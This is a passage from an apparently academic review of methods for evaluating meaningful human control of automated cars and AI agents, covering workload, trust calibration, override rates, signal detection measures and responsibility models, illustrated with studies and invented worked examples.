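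*Human Mental Workload*, a survey of the field, lists diagnosticity among the criteria for a good measure, meaning that it should detect a change in workload and identify the cause. The total NASA-TLX score does not identify the cause of the two drivers' workload. An eye-tracker or a few SAGAT questions might, since the driver who was answering messages would probably not know about the cyclist ahead. Pina and colleagues admit that their laboratory had neglected to measure where operators directed their attention, even though it specialised in supervisory control.

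*Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* points out that low workload can lead to errors through boredom and distraction. An evaluator who sees a very low workload score should therefore check what the driver was doing, especially if the car depends on the driver to notice its mistakes.

### Workload as evidence of capacity

Workload scores can show whether a person had the capacity to exercise control. This matters for tracing because someone already overloaded may be unable to prevent an unwanted outcome.

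Suppose a company assigns one remote operator to five automated cars and names the operator as responsible for preventing collisions. With one car, the operator answers the beeps in 0.4 seconds on average and misses none. With five, the operator averages 1.5 seconds and misses half. These invented results would be strong evidence against the arrangement, however well trained the operator was and however willing to accept responsibility. If the operator had remained fast with five cars, this objection would fail, but the company would still have to show that the operator understood the cars and their own role.

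Workload evidence is much better if it comes from the moments when somebody had to act. Consider a trip with 29 minutes at a workload of 20 and one minute at 95, when the car signals for help at a crowded junction. The average is 22.5, which hides the driver's overload. A questionnaire after the trip does not measure even this average. Babaei and colleagues cite an argument that such ratings reflect the average, peak and total workload in unknown proportions. A secondary task is more useful than a questionnaire here because its results are timestamped, but the evaluator must check that its beeps do not cause the overload.

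Workload is much less informative about tracking. A driver with capacity to spare may let the car pass 80 centimetres from a cyclist, and a well-designed car may leave enough room even when its driver is exhausted. The score can help explain a tracking failure that the evaluator has already found. If drivers steer out for cyclists on quiet roads but not in heavy traffic, high workload is a likely reason.

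### Trust scales

Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the best-known trust questionnaire in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, for instance that it is dependable. Many evaluators reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

Some statements, such as the one about integrity, fit a car awkwardly. Another is "I am familiar with the system", and agreeing with it raises the score. A driver who is used to the car crowding cyclists may therefore score higher on trust for knowing about a fault.

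Newer scales separate some of these elements. Moritz Körber's questionnaire has 19 statements and gives separate scores for the system's reliability, its understandability and predictability, the person's familiarity with it, the intentions of its developers, the person's general readiness to trust, and their overall trust. The understandability score comes closest to the technical understanding that tracing requires, but it is based on people's own opinion of how well they understand the system. On Kristin Schaefer's scale for robots, people estimate the percentage of the time that a robot will, for example, function successfully, and an evaluator can compare that estimate with what the robot actually does.

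All these scales measure a person's attitude towards a system as a means to their own goals. The definition of trust that Nordhoff and Hagenzieker use, which goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review, mentions only those goals. A driver in a hurry can have good grounds for trusting a car that gets past cyclists quickly, but the score does not reflect the cyclists' reasons for wanting more room.

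### Calibration

Lee and See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than high trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A person overtrusts a system if their trust exceeds its capabilities, and distrusts it if their trust falls short. An evaluator therefore cannot measure calibration with a trust questionnaire alone, because they also need to know what the system can do.

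Srivastava and colleagues included this comparison in their Mars landing study by measuring trust in a computer that was always right about the landing path and in another that was right only 60 per cent of the time. A high trust score could be appropriate for the first computer but excessive for the second.

Lee and See also considered how specific trust is, meaning whether it varies between a system's functions and from one occasion to another. This matters for any system that performs poorly in some situations. In the invented figures below, the car makes 100 passes, and the evaluator counts how often it gives the required room.

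| What the car passes | Passes | Enough room | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 86 | 86% |

A driver who expects the car to leave enough room 86 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated overall. If the driver expects the same with cyclists, they overestimate the car by 36 percentage points where a mistake would do the most harm. Asking about cyclists separately would reveal this and give the evaluator useful evidence about whether the driver has the understanding that tracing requires.

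The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as success. If every pass without a collision counts, the car may succeed 100 times out of 100, and a driver who trusts it completely is calibrated even if half the cyclists got less room than the law requires. Trust can also be perfectly calibrated when tracking is poor, since a driver can rightly distrust a car that handles cyclists badly.

### Trust and reliance

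Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's interviews show that people can use a system often without trusting it. Of their participants, 93 per cent said they trusted Autopilot, but only 42 per cent said they trusted "Full Self-Driving Beta", an early version of a system that also drives in cities. Yet on a five-point scale of how often they used each system, the average was 4.11 for Autopilot and 4.50 for Full Self-Driving Beta. The two averages do not cover quite the same people, since 18 per cent had only Autopilot. Many participants were also enthusiasts who liked testing new technology. One engineer said he felt safe because he loved testing such systems, and would not care if the car drove him off a cliff. An evaluator would be wrong to infer trust from frequent use, or safety from this engineer's answer.

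The interviews also suggest that high trust can weaken supervision. Participants linked trust to taking their eyes off the road, hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals. Most understood the system correctly. Nine in ten, for example, said that Autopilot required hands on the wheel, but one of them admitted keeping his hands there only because the car required it. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding the automation correctly did not guarantee proper use. In Victor's test-track experiments, drivers also gave misplaced trust as one of the reasons for crashing.

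High trust is a doubtful sign of control in any system that relies on a human to catch its errors. It may mean that the driver trusts the system because it has performed well, or that the driver has stopped checking it. Low trust is also ambiguous, since a wary driver may supervise closely or may switch off a feature that would have prevented a crash.

### Feeling safe and being tracked

In its earlier trust questionnaire, the Delft group assumed a link between trust and tracking without testing it. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They reanalysed the Tesla interviews, keeping 99 of the 103 after quality checks, and compared what drivers felt with whether the car had tracked their reasons.

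A computer program first searched the transcripts for words about braking, accelerating, changing lanes or keeping to a lane. It retrieved a passage if a word about safety or trust appeared within about the next 20 words. The researchers then read each passage and classified the driver's feeling and the car's behaviour. They counted a reason as tracked if the car did what the driver expected in that manoeuvre. For instance, if a driver wanted to change lanes smoothly, the car had to do so in a way the driver considered smooth.

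Adding up their results for the four driving tasks gives these totals.

| What the driver expressed | Reason tracked | Reason not tracked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 | 24 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 | 10 |

When drivers felt safe, the car had tracked their reason in 41 of 54 instances, or 76 per cent. This is better than guessing, since the car tracked the reason in 45 per cent of all 91 instances about safety. When drivers felt unsafe, the car had always failed to track their reason. The correlation between feeling safe and tracking is about .75.

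The car failed to track the driver's reason in 50 instances, and the driver felt safe in 13 of them (26 per cent). An evaluator who relied on drivers' feelings to find failures would have missed about one in four. The proportion varied with the task. Drivers felt safe in 4 of the 9 failures in changing lanes, 7 of the 28 in braking, 2 of the 10 in accelerating and none of the 3 in keeping to a lane.

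The difference between the two figures matters when failures are rare. Suppose the car fails to track the driver's reason in 20 of 1,000 manoeuvres and that drivers' feelings are as accurate as they were in the interviews. Drivers would feel safe in all 980 successful manoeuvres and in about 5 of the failures. The car would have tracked the driver's reason in 99.5 per cent of the manoeuvres that felt safe, but drivers would still have felt safe in a quarter of the failures.

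Trust seems to be a slightly better indicator than safety. Drivers trusted the car in 24 instances, and it had tracked their reason in 22 of them. The other two were among the 11 failures, so the trust measure missed 18 per cent of failures, compared with 26 per cent for safety. Eleven failures are too few to establish a difference. Even if they were independent, the true proportion missed could be from about 5 to 48 per cent.

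### Why the table may flatter or wrong the drivers

Suryana and colleagues quote passages that help explain why drivers could feel safe during a failure. Some felt safe because they could take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Others assumed that the car made better driving decisions than they did. One driver was impressed when it moved into a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

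Not all of these are full tracking failures. Suryana and colleagues judged the car alone, but the condition concerns the car and driver together. At the stop sign, the driver noticed the mistake and braked, so the combined system did respond to the reason for stopping. In the other case, the car went against the driver's expectation about the lane but served the more distal reason of arriving sooner. If a stricter analyst classified such passages as tracked, there would be fewer failures in which the driver felt safe. But some drivers who felt unsafe presumably also braked in time, so feeling unsafe would no longer be a perfect sign of failure.

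A more serious problem is that both sides of the comparison came from the same driver. The researchers had no recording of the drive, and judged what the car had done from the same few sentences in which the driver said how it felt. A driver who complains that the car felt unsafe because it braked too hard is reporting both the feeling and the failure. This could account for much of the perfect result in the "felt unsafe" row. A shared method can inflate a correlation here, as it did in the schoolchildren's ratings.

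For the same reason, the table leaves out any failure that the driver never noticed. If the car passed a cyclist too closely while the driver was looking away, the incident would not come up in the interview. Drivers cannot feel unsafe because of a failure they did not notice, so the true proportion of failures missed by relying on their feelings is probably higher than 26 per cent. The conclusion that failures in dangerous situations always went with feeling unsafe has the same weakness, because it covers only dangers that drivers recognised. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that drivers' perceptions may differ from what happened on the road, and recommend adding data recorded by the vehicle.

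The instances are also not independent. One driver was impressed by the faster lane and also reported feeling unsafe when the car merged onto a motorway, so one person's temperament or way of speaking can affect several entries. The safety and trust results overlap because the program counted the word "comfort" toward both. Ninety-one instances therefore carry less information than 91 separate drivers would, and any margin of error calculated from the totals is too narrow.

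The drivers were also not typical. They volunteered through social media, 91 per cent were men, and 30 per cent were engineers. Less enthusiastic drivers might feel unsafe more often, including when the car is doing what they want. The software they described dates from the first half of 2022.

Finally, Suryana and colleagues counted only the driver's own reasons, and only those close to the action, such as how hard to brake. They recognise that other road users and manufacturers may also have reasons the car ought to track. One participant recalled that an early version of the automatic lane change cut other drivers off. He objected, so the analysis could count it as a failure. A driver who liked getting ahead might have described the same manoeuvre as quick and safe, and the analysis would then have counted it as a success.

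## Judging takeovers, overrides and reaction times

Workload and trust scores mostly depend on what drivers say about themselves. Intervention measures look like better evidence of control because a car's log records when a driver took the wheel and changed the car's path. But the log does not show which takeovers were necessary, or how often the driver should have taken over and did not.

### What evaluators count and time

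The simplest intervention measure is the number of takeovers per trip. An override rate is the share of a system's decisions that a person reverses, and an approval rate is the share they let stand. Reaction time runs from the start of a problem, or from an alarm, to the person's first response. Evaluators judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the driver turned the wheel, how smoothly the car moved or how close it came to a crash. They often measure closeness by time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

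Average reaction times can mislead because they leave out failures that got no response. In an invented test with ten failures, Maria responds to all ten, in 1.8 seconds on average. Tom responds to only five, in 1.0 second on average. An evaluator who compared only the averages would conclude that Tom was the better supervisor.

### Why a bare rate is ambiguous

If a driver never overrides a car, the car may have made no mistakes, or the driver may not have been checking. The driver may also have seen the mistakes and been unable or unwilling to act. A high override rate can come from a vigilant driver, a poor car, or a nervous driver who keeps interfering with a good one.

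*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, gives an example from hiring. Software that evaluates job interviews may misjudge applicants when the sound quality is low and discriminate against non-native English speakers. The framework lists the risk that these failures go undetected because there are many applicants and little time.

Suppose a reviewer approves all 300 of the software's evaluations in a three-hour session. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer checked them, because a careful reviewer would also approve every evaluation if the software made no mistakes. But the reviewer spent an average of 36 seconds on each applicant, which is too short to listen to an interview, so the reviewer probably did not check.

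Past research does not justify assuming either explanation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites work in which people relied too much on automated systems and missed wrong or unfair outputs, and cases in which operators caught the system's errors. Training operators and showing them the system's confidence can help, but not consistently.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. An override rate cannot show that oversight had this effect, because a person can replace a good decision with a bad one.

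### Hits, misses and false alarms

Verhagen and colleagues propose using signal detection theory to distinguish these cases for their firefighting robot. Psychologists apply the theory to tasks where people have to tell a signal from background noise. A decision the robot keeps may or may not be morally sensitive, and the operator can take it over or leave it to the robot, so there are four possible outcomes.

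In the invented figures below, the robot keeps 100 decisions, of which 20 are in fact morally sensitive. Each operator takes back 20 decisions.

| Outcome | Decision | What the operator did | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Sensitive | Took it back | 16 | 4 |
| Miss | Sensitive | Left it with the robot | 4 | 16 |
| False alarm | Not sensitive | Took it back | 4 | 16 |
| Correct rejection | Not sensitive | Left it with the robot | 76 | 64 |

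Both operators have an override rate of 20 per cent, but A overrode 16 of the 20 sensitive decisions and B only 4. B did no better than an operator would on average by overriding a fifth of all decisions at random.

Verhagen and colleagues use two rates to describe such results. The *hit rate* is the share of sensitive decisions that the operator took back, which is 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. The *true discovery rate* is the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary, which in this case is also 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. Two of the five experts they consulted thought that only the hit rate was important for meaningful human control. In their view, stepping in when the robot is doing well does little harm, but failing to step in when it is not matters a great deal.

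This view overrates operators who intervene too often. An operator who took back all 100 decisions would have a perfect hit rate without distinguishing sensitive decisions from ordinary ones. The robot would also save that operator no work. In a car, an unnecessary swerve can cause a crash.

A better reason for caution about the true discovery rate is that it depends on the robot as well as the operator. Suppose engineers improve the robot so that only 5 of the 100 decisions it keeps are sensitive. If A performs exactly as well as before, A will take back 4 of these and about 5 of the 95 ordinary ones. A's true discovery rate then falls from 80 to about 46 per cent, and the override rate from 20 to about 9 per cent.

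An evaluator also needs to know about the misses, which an ordinary override log does not record. To find them, the evaluator has to plant errors in a simulation or ask someone else to review the decisions that the operator left alone. The hit rate is also imprecise when there are few errors. With 16 hits out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's hit rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent.

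### Sensitivity and bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the same theory to AI oversight in general. They argue that effective oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can detect errors. *Response bias* is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

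The usual index of sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The false alarm rate is the share of ordinary cases in which the person intervened, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Operator A has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent (4 out of 80), so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. Operator B's rates are both 20 per cent, so d′ is 0 and B cannot tell the two kinds of decision apart.

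Response bias can change the override rate without any change in sensitivity. If A's d′ stayed at 2.5 but A became more reluctant to intervene, A might catch 12 of the 20 sensitive decisions with 1 false alarm, for an override rate of 13 per cent. If A instead became more willing to intervene, with the same d′, A might catch 18 with about 9 false alarms, for a rate of about 27 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the doubled override rate could easily conclude that A had become better at finding errors.

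The distinction between sensitivity and bias also matters for deciding what to improve. Telling operators to take over whenever in doubt makes them readier to intervene but does not help them recognise a sensitive decision, whereas teaching them that the robot makes mistakes in thick smoke might. Langer and colleagues discuss how features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and bias. In one large experiment, personnel and banking professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory program as from a fair one, which suggests very low sensitivity to discrimination, whatever their override rate was.

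An override requires both detecting an error and acting on it, so a driver who notices that the car will pass a cyclist too closely but does nothing counts as having missed the error. A SAGAT freeze could show what the driver had noticed.

### What counts as an error

Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The same applies to the car that gave 10 of 20 cyclists less room than the law requires. If the driver never intervened and the car hit nobody, the driver's score depends on what counts as an error. If only a collision counts, the driver made 20 correct rejections, but if a breach of the legal distance counts, the driver made 10 correct rejections and 10 misses, and the hit rate is zero.

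Signal detection scores can therefore be evidence about tracking only if the standard reflects the reasons that ought to govern the system. If it does, a hit means that the person supplied a response the machine had failed to make. Suppose 100 morally sensitive decisions arise during a shift, and the robot hands over 80 of them and wrongly keeps 20. With Operator A, a human makes 96 of the 100 decisions, and with Operator B only 84. But if the robot handed over all 100, a human would make every sensitive decision and the operator would have no hit rate. A hit rate describes how well the person compensates for the machine's failures, so an evaluator also has to know how often the machine fails.

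Hits and misses are weaker evidence about tracing, because the same behaviour can have different causes. A driver may swerve away from a cyclist by reflex, without understanding what the car can do or who would be responsible for a crash. An operator may miss a sensitive decision through ignorance or overload. All five of Verhagen's experts thought that misses caused by overload indicated a lack of meaningful human control. One said that in such cases the operator's capacity was lower than their responsibility.

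Suryana concludes in the Delft dissertation that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking in particular interactions, but that behaviour alone is not enough to infer tracing. The evidence comes from simulator research, including an experiment on how drivers' interventions relate to their sense of control.

### Shared and traded steering

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to drive a simulated car wearing a virtual reality headset. Each trip covered 1.4 kilometres of rural road and took a little under two minutes. The speed was fixed at 50 kilometres an hour, so participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, between oncoming cars. After some practice, each participant made one trip without automation and eight with it, four in each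 of two steering modes.

In *traded control*, the automation steers until the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force, and then it stops steering completely. It resumes once the driver has eased off for more than a second. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel the automation's steering input and continually correct it.

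On every automated trip, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the motorcycle, and would hit the motorcyclist unless the driver intervened in time. Drivers had to notice the problem themselves, so this design avoids a weakness of takeover times that start with an alarm. But the researchers had told them that the automation might detect objects wrongly, and it failed on every trip, so they were probably more alert than drivers who go for weeks without a failure.

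After each automated trip, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. These were that they:

- had sufficient control over the car
- felt that the car understood their intentions
- understood the car's behaviour
- felt that they and the car were working towards the same goal
- felt responsible for the driving task
- felt safe
- trusted the car

George and colleagues based the statements, except those about safety and trust, on the four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. They left out the moral domain because it was the same in both steering modes.

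Under shared control, drivers reacted faster, took over more often and used less peak force than under traded control. They also kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist, measured as time to collision. These results favour shared control, but the researchers defined takeovers differently in the two modes. Under traded control, a takeover was a push strong enough to switch off the automation, while under shared control it was any moment when the driver and the automation began to work against each other. The driver's first response, which ended the reaction time, was also defined differently in each mode, so some of the difference in results may come from the definitions.

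Time to collision does not have this problem and was also better under shared control, but the evidence for that difference is weaker. If the modes were equal, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, and the researchers tested eight such differences.

### One confirmed prediction out of fifteen

George and colleagues also predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they rated the trip. For example, they expected drivers who took over more often to feel more responsible, since these drivers had more influence on the car's path.

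| Rating | Behaviour expected to go with a higher rating | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | Faster reactions, less force, fewer steering reversals, smoother driving, longer time to collision | Slower reactions went with higher ratings, no evidence for the rest |
| The car understood me | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Confirmed for conflict, no evidence for takeovers |
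| I understood the car | Less steering conflict, fewer steering reversals | No evidence |
| Working together | Less steering conflict, less force, fewer steering reversals, fewer takeovers | No evidence |
| Responsible | More takeovers, larger departure from the automation's path | No evidence |

The one confirmed link is that the more steering conflict a trip had, the less drivers felt that the car understood them (slope −0.34). Steering conflict is high when the driver and the automation push the wheel in opposite directions. Fifteen independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive more than half the time, but this result is unlikely to be one, because its p-value of 0.001 is also below the stricter threshold of 0.05 ÷ 15, or about 0.003.

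The result for reaction times (p = 0.014) does not pass that threshold, so it needs repeating. Still, drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, which is a problem for using fast reactions as a sign of control. One possible explanation is complacency, where drivers who feel in control relax and respond late. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers felt more in control and reacted faster under shared control. But that comparison does not rule out complacency. Their analysis already adjusted for the difference between modes, so slower reactions could still go with feeling more in control within each mode.

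They suggest instead that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, and that a large correction feels more like being in control. If so, a driver who steers gently away from the motorcyclist early may report less control than one who wrenches the wheel at the last moment, even though an evaluator looking for meaningful human control would normally prefer the early correction.

The number of takeovers did not predict any of the three ratings that George and colleagues expected it to, including responsibility. One possible reason is that drivers rated responsibility highly in both modes, which leaves little variation to predict. Another is that the count covers a whole trip and combines very different events, including both hits and false alarms in signal detection terms. If a driver took over 12 times and only one of these was to avoid the motorcyclist, the total mostly reflects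 the driver's preferences about when to change lanes. George and colleagues recommend that future studies examine particular events instead of whole trips.

The study's sample may also have been too small to detect real relations. The 24 participants made 192 automated trips, but trips by the same person are not independent. The lack of evidence that takeovers predict felt responsibility therefore does not show that there is no relation.

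### Feeling understood by a car that never adapts

The confirmed link has a more basic problem as evidence of control. The automation followed a prerecorded path, and its settings never adapted to the individual driver. It could give way when a driver pushed the wheel, but it did not learn what the driver wanted or choose a different path as a result. Participants still rated it as understanding them better when they had less conflict with it. A driver who happened to like the recorded path would have felt little resistance and could easily have concluded that the car understood them.

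The rating therefore varied even though the car's ability to adapt to the driver did not. On Borsboom and colleagues' view of validity, this means the rating cannot measure that ability. George and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and add that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to make drivers feel understood. They also suggest that manufacturers could include assessments of this kind in the safety case they give a regulator. If the regulator accepted the ratings as evidence of tracking, it might approve a car because its steering felt pleasant.

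Low steering conflict isn't a good sign of tracking either. When the car headed for the motorcyclist, the driver had to steer against the automation to prevent a crash. That conflict was how the motorcyclist's safety influenced the path of the car and driver together. A driver who didn't resist would have had very little conflict until the collision.

The participants' written answers help explain some of the ratings. Several felt that control was being taken away when the wheel pushed against their intentions, and some felt more in control because they could easily override the automation. One said they felt less in control because they couldn't change the speed. Sorting such answers took a good deal of judgement, and two researchers at first agreed on only 38 of the 57 factors they had identified. They settled the rest by discussion.

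George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came mostly from the university, and many had little experience with automated cars. People may also take more risks in a simulator than on a road. The survey used only one statement per concept, which is a crude measure, and the researchers omitted questions about situation awareness and workload to keep it short. The responsibility statement covers whether drivers felt responsible, but not whether anyone could trace an outcome to them. George and colleagues also warn that drivers may report being in control when they have little ability or authority to affect what happens.

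### Taking decisions back from an AI agent

Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports an experiment that comes closer to the hit-and-miss scheme. Seventy-two people supervised a simulated firefighting agent that predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6. If the prediction exceeded a threshold, the agent passed the decision to the participant; otherwise it kept the decision. Participants could always take a decision back or give one to the agent.

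Each participant worked with two versions of the agent. The less autonomous version had a threshold of 3.5 and passed 71 per cent of the decisions to the participants, while the more autonomous version had a threshold of 5.0 and passed on 19 per cent. Each participant also received one of three kinds of explanation. One gave only the predicted sensitivity, another gave the predicted sensitivity and how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the prediction, and the third gave the predicted sensitivity and the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

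Verhagen measured the *agreement rate*, the share of the agent's allocations that a participant did not override. He considers it closely aligned with meaningful human control because it shows whether people actively intervened or passively complied. But both the agreement rate and the overall control score, which he calculated with the evaluation cascade, were higher with the less autonomous version, so fewer overrides went with more control. Any approval rate depends on how much there is to object to, and participants probably agreed more with this version because it already gave them most of the decisions.

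People whose explanations listed the possible consequences also overrode the agent more often, mostly to take decisions themselves. The overall association was weak, at 0.086, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. With the more autonomous version, these participants took back a growing share of decisions as the predicted sensitivity rose above 4.1, while the shares for the other two groups stayed roughly level. This suggests that the list of consequences made people more willing to intervene and better at choosing when. The improvement in choosing when to intervene is uncertain, because each point in the comparison rests on about 25 decisions on average, and some on as few as 12.

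Verhagen judged participants' interventions against a predicted sensitivity of about 4.2, the level at which a survey had shown people would begin to feel uncomfortable about an agent making the decision. With the more autonomous version, taking back a decision below this level counted as inefficient, and leaving a decision above it to the agent counted as a missed intervention.

For example, one of Verhagen's formulas applies to the decision whether to send a firefighter to rescue a critically injured victim when the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire. It predicts a sensitivity of 6.47 minus 0.05 for each minute that the building will hold. With 48 minutes left, the prediction is 4.07, and a participant who takes back the decision has intervened inefficiently. With 44 minutes left, it is 4.27, and a participant who does not take it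 back has missed an intervention.

The standard relies on the agent's own predictions, which is a more important problem than the fact that four minutes can reverse the score, since any standard has a borderline. The formula leaves out, for example, how many firefighters would be in danger. A participant who noticed that this made a decision more serious than predicted, and took the decision back from the agent, could lose points. The original scheme compared the robot's classification with the true situation, whereas the experiment could detect only errors caused by setting the agent's threshold too high, not those caused by a wrong prediction.

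The intervention score also had little influence on the overall control score, which is the lowest of its five component scores. Interaction with the agent was the lowest component in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for understanding the agent. The explanations changed how often people intervened but had no statistically significant effect on the overall score.

The explanations and the agent's autonomy did not affect the proportion of victims rescued either. The additional overrides therefore had no measurable benefit by the EDPS's criterion of a positive impact on outcomes. This result may be weak evidence about oversight in a real fire, because Verhagen designed the tasks so that nearly everyone could complete them, and most participants rescued every victim.

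Most of the 22 participants interviewed said they trusted the agent and found it competent, predictable and ethical, which gives some reasons why they left decisions with it. But 34 of the 72 participants had not noticed any difference between the two versions, even though one kept 29 per cent of the decisions for itself and the other 81 per cent. Some of those who approved of the agent may therefore not have realised how many decisions they were leaving to it.

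## Comparing felt responsibility with actual responsibility

Tracing requires somebody who is both aware of their responsibility and fit to bear it. Evaluators can get evidence of awareness by asking operators whether they feel responsible, as the simulator study with the motorcyclist did. The answers don't establish fitness, because a driver may feel responsible for a car that they barely understand or could not have stopped.

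### Four things people call responsibility

Suppose the supervised car hits a cyclist. An evaluator could ask four different questions about the driver:

- *Felt responsibility:* did the driver feel answerable for what the car did?
- *Causal influence:* how much did the outcome depend on the driver rather than on the car?
- *Understanding:* did the driver know how the car treats cyclists and when it fails?
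- *Blameworthiness:* is it fair to blame the driver?

Felt and actual responsibility can differ. A driver who had half a second to react may feel guilty for years without deserving any blame. The engineer who set the passing distance may feel no guilt despite having had great influence and full understanding. Philosophers and lawyers also speak of role responsibility, which means the duties assigned to a person. A manufacturer can create such a role by writing it into the manual, but this doesn't give the driver influence or understanding.

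Tracing depends mostly on whether a person understands the system and understands that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Because of the word "legitimately", it also depends on whether the person would be blameworthy, since a driver can correctly understand that blame would be fair only if it would be.

### The human share of an outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate causal influence. They ask how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows what the automation has decided, and how much of that uncertainty remains afterwards. In their model the remainder can come only from the human. For a system that recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person, the formula is:

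Responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the recommendation and Z is the action taken. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. Entropy is the sum of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed.

In an invented example, a car meets 100 cyclists and recommends waiting behind 50 of them and passing the other 50. The driver follows 45 recommendations of each kind and reverses 5. The car therefore waits 50 times and passes 50 times, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the driver's choice 90 per cent of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or 0.47 bits. Dividing this by H(Z) gives the driver 47 per cent of the responsibility. This is much higher than the 10 per cent override rate because the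 formula measures how unpredictable the driver's choices are, not how many recommendations the driver reverses.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies targets and needs an operator's involvement to attack them. They assume a rational operator who knows how good the weapon is. If the weapon's d′ is more than double the operator's, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent. If both are equally poor at recognising targets, the share is 60 to 80 per cent, because the weapon's classification adds little to the operator's own judgement. The share also rises when the operator and designers value the outcomes differently, since a rational operator then relies less on the weapon, even if it is better at recognising targets.

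In the model, the operator's share of responsibility is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it, because the model does not account for time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

### What people contributed and what they thought they contributed

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students played factory inspectors who accepted or rejected items by length. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. The researchers varied the overlap to make the task hard (d′ = 1) or easy (d′ = 2.3). A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each item. Every student worked with a poor system (d′ = 1) and a good one (d′ = 2.3).

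In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two good systems. Designers had tuned one to miss almost no defects, so it also showed red for 65 per cent of the intact items.

The theoretical share in the table is what a perfectly rational person would contribute. The measured share comes from the students' choices, and the last column shows how they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

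| Person | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of .98 between the theoretical and measured shares, and .94 between the measured shares and the self-ratings. Recalculating both from the averages in the table gives the same figures. But both correlations use only six group averages, so they do not show that individuals who contributed more also gave higher ratings.

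A correlation also does not measure how far one set of numbers lies above another. Poor inspectors with a good system should have contributed 12 per cent but contributed 43 to 46 per cent. They overrated their own ability, and their extra influence did harm. They reached a d′ of 2.0 with the system's help, but would have matched the system's own 2.3 by copying its light. An evaluator who treated a larger human share as better control would have preferred the inspectors who interfered too much.

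The three statements behind the self-ratings concern whether students used the system's indications, relied on them more than on their own judgement, and could have done as well without them, so the self-ratings are not quite ratings of responsibility either. Students also rated a separate statement that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Their agreement with it was higher than their self-rated contribution in every condition. In the first experiment, for example, poor inspectors with a good system gave 2.5 for their own contribution but 4.3 for the human's responsibility. The scales are not strictly comparable, but the students may well have thought that people can be responsible for more than they contribute.

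Douer and Meyer normalised the scores before comparing them, which removes this difference in level. In the second experiment, the normalised self-ratings and measured shares were identical, which they take as a sign that people judged their contribution accurately. But with only two conditions, standardising the averages makes any two measures identical if both rise together.

People's self-ratings also seem to have depended on more than what they had done. In the first experiment, their actual contribution accounted for only about a third of the conditions' effect on the self-ratings. When the analysis included impressions of ability, how good the system seemed was the most important link between the conditions and the self-ratings. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel that they contribute less by giving a car a more impressive display, even if their influence stayed the same.

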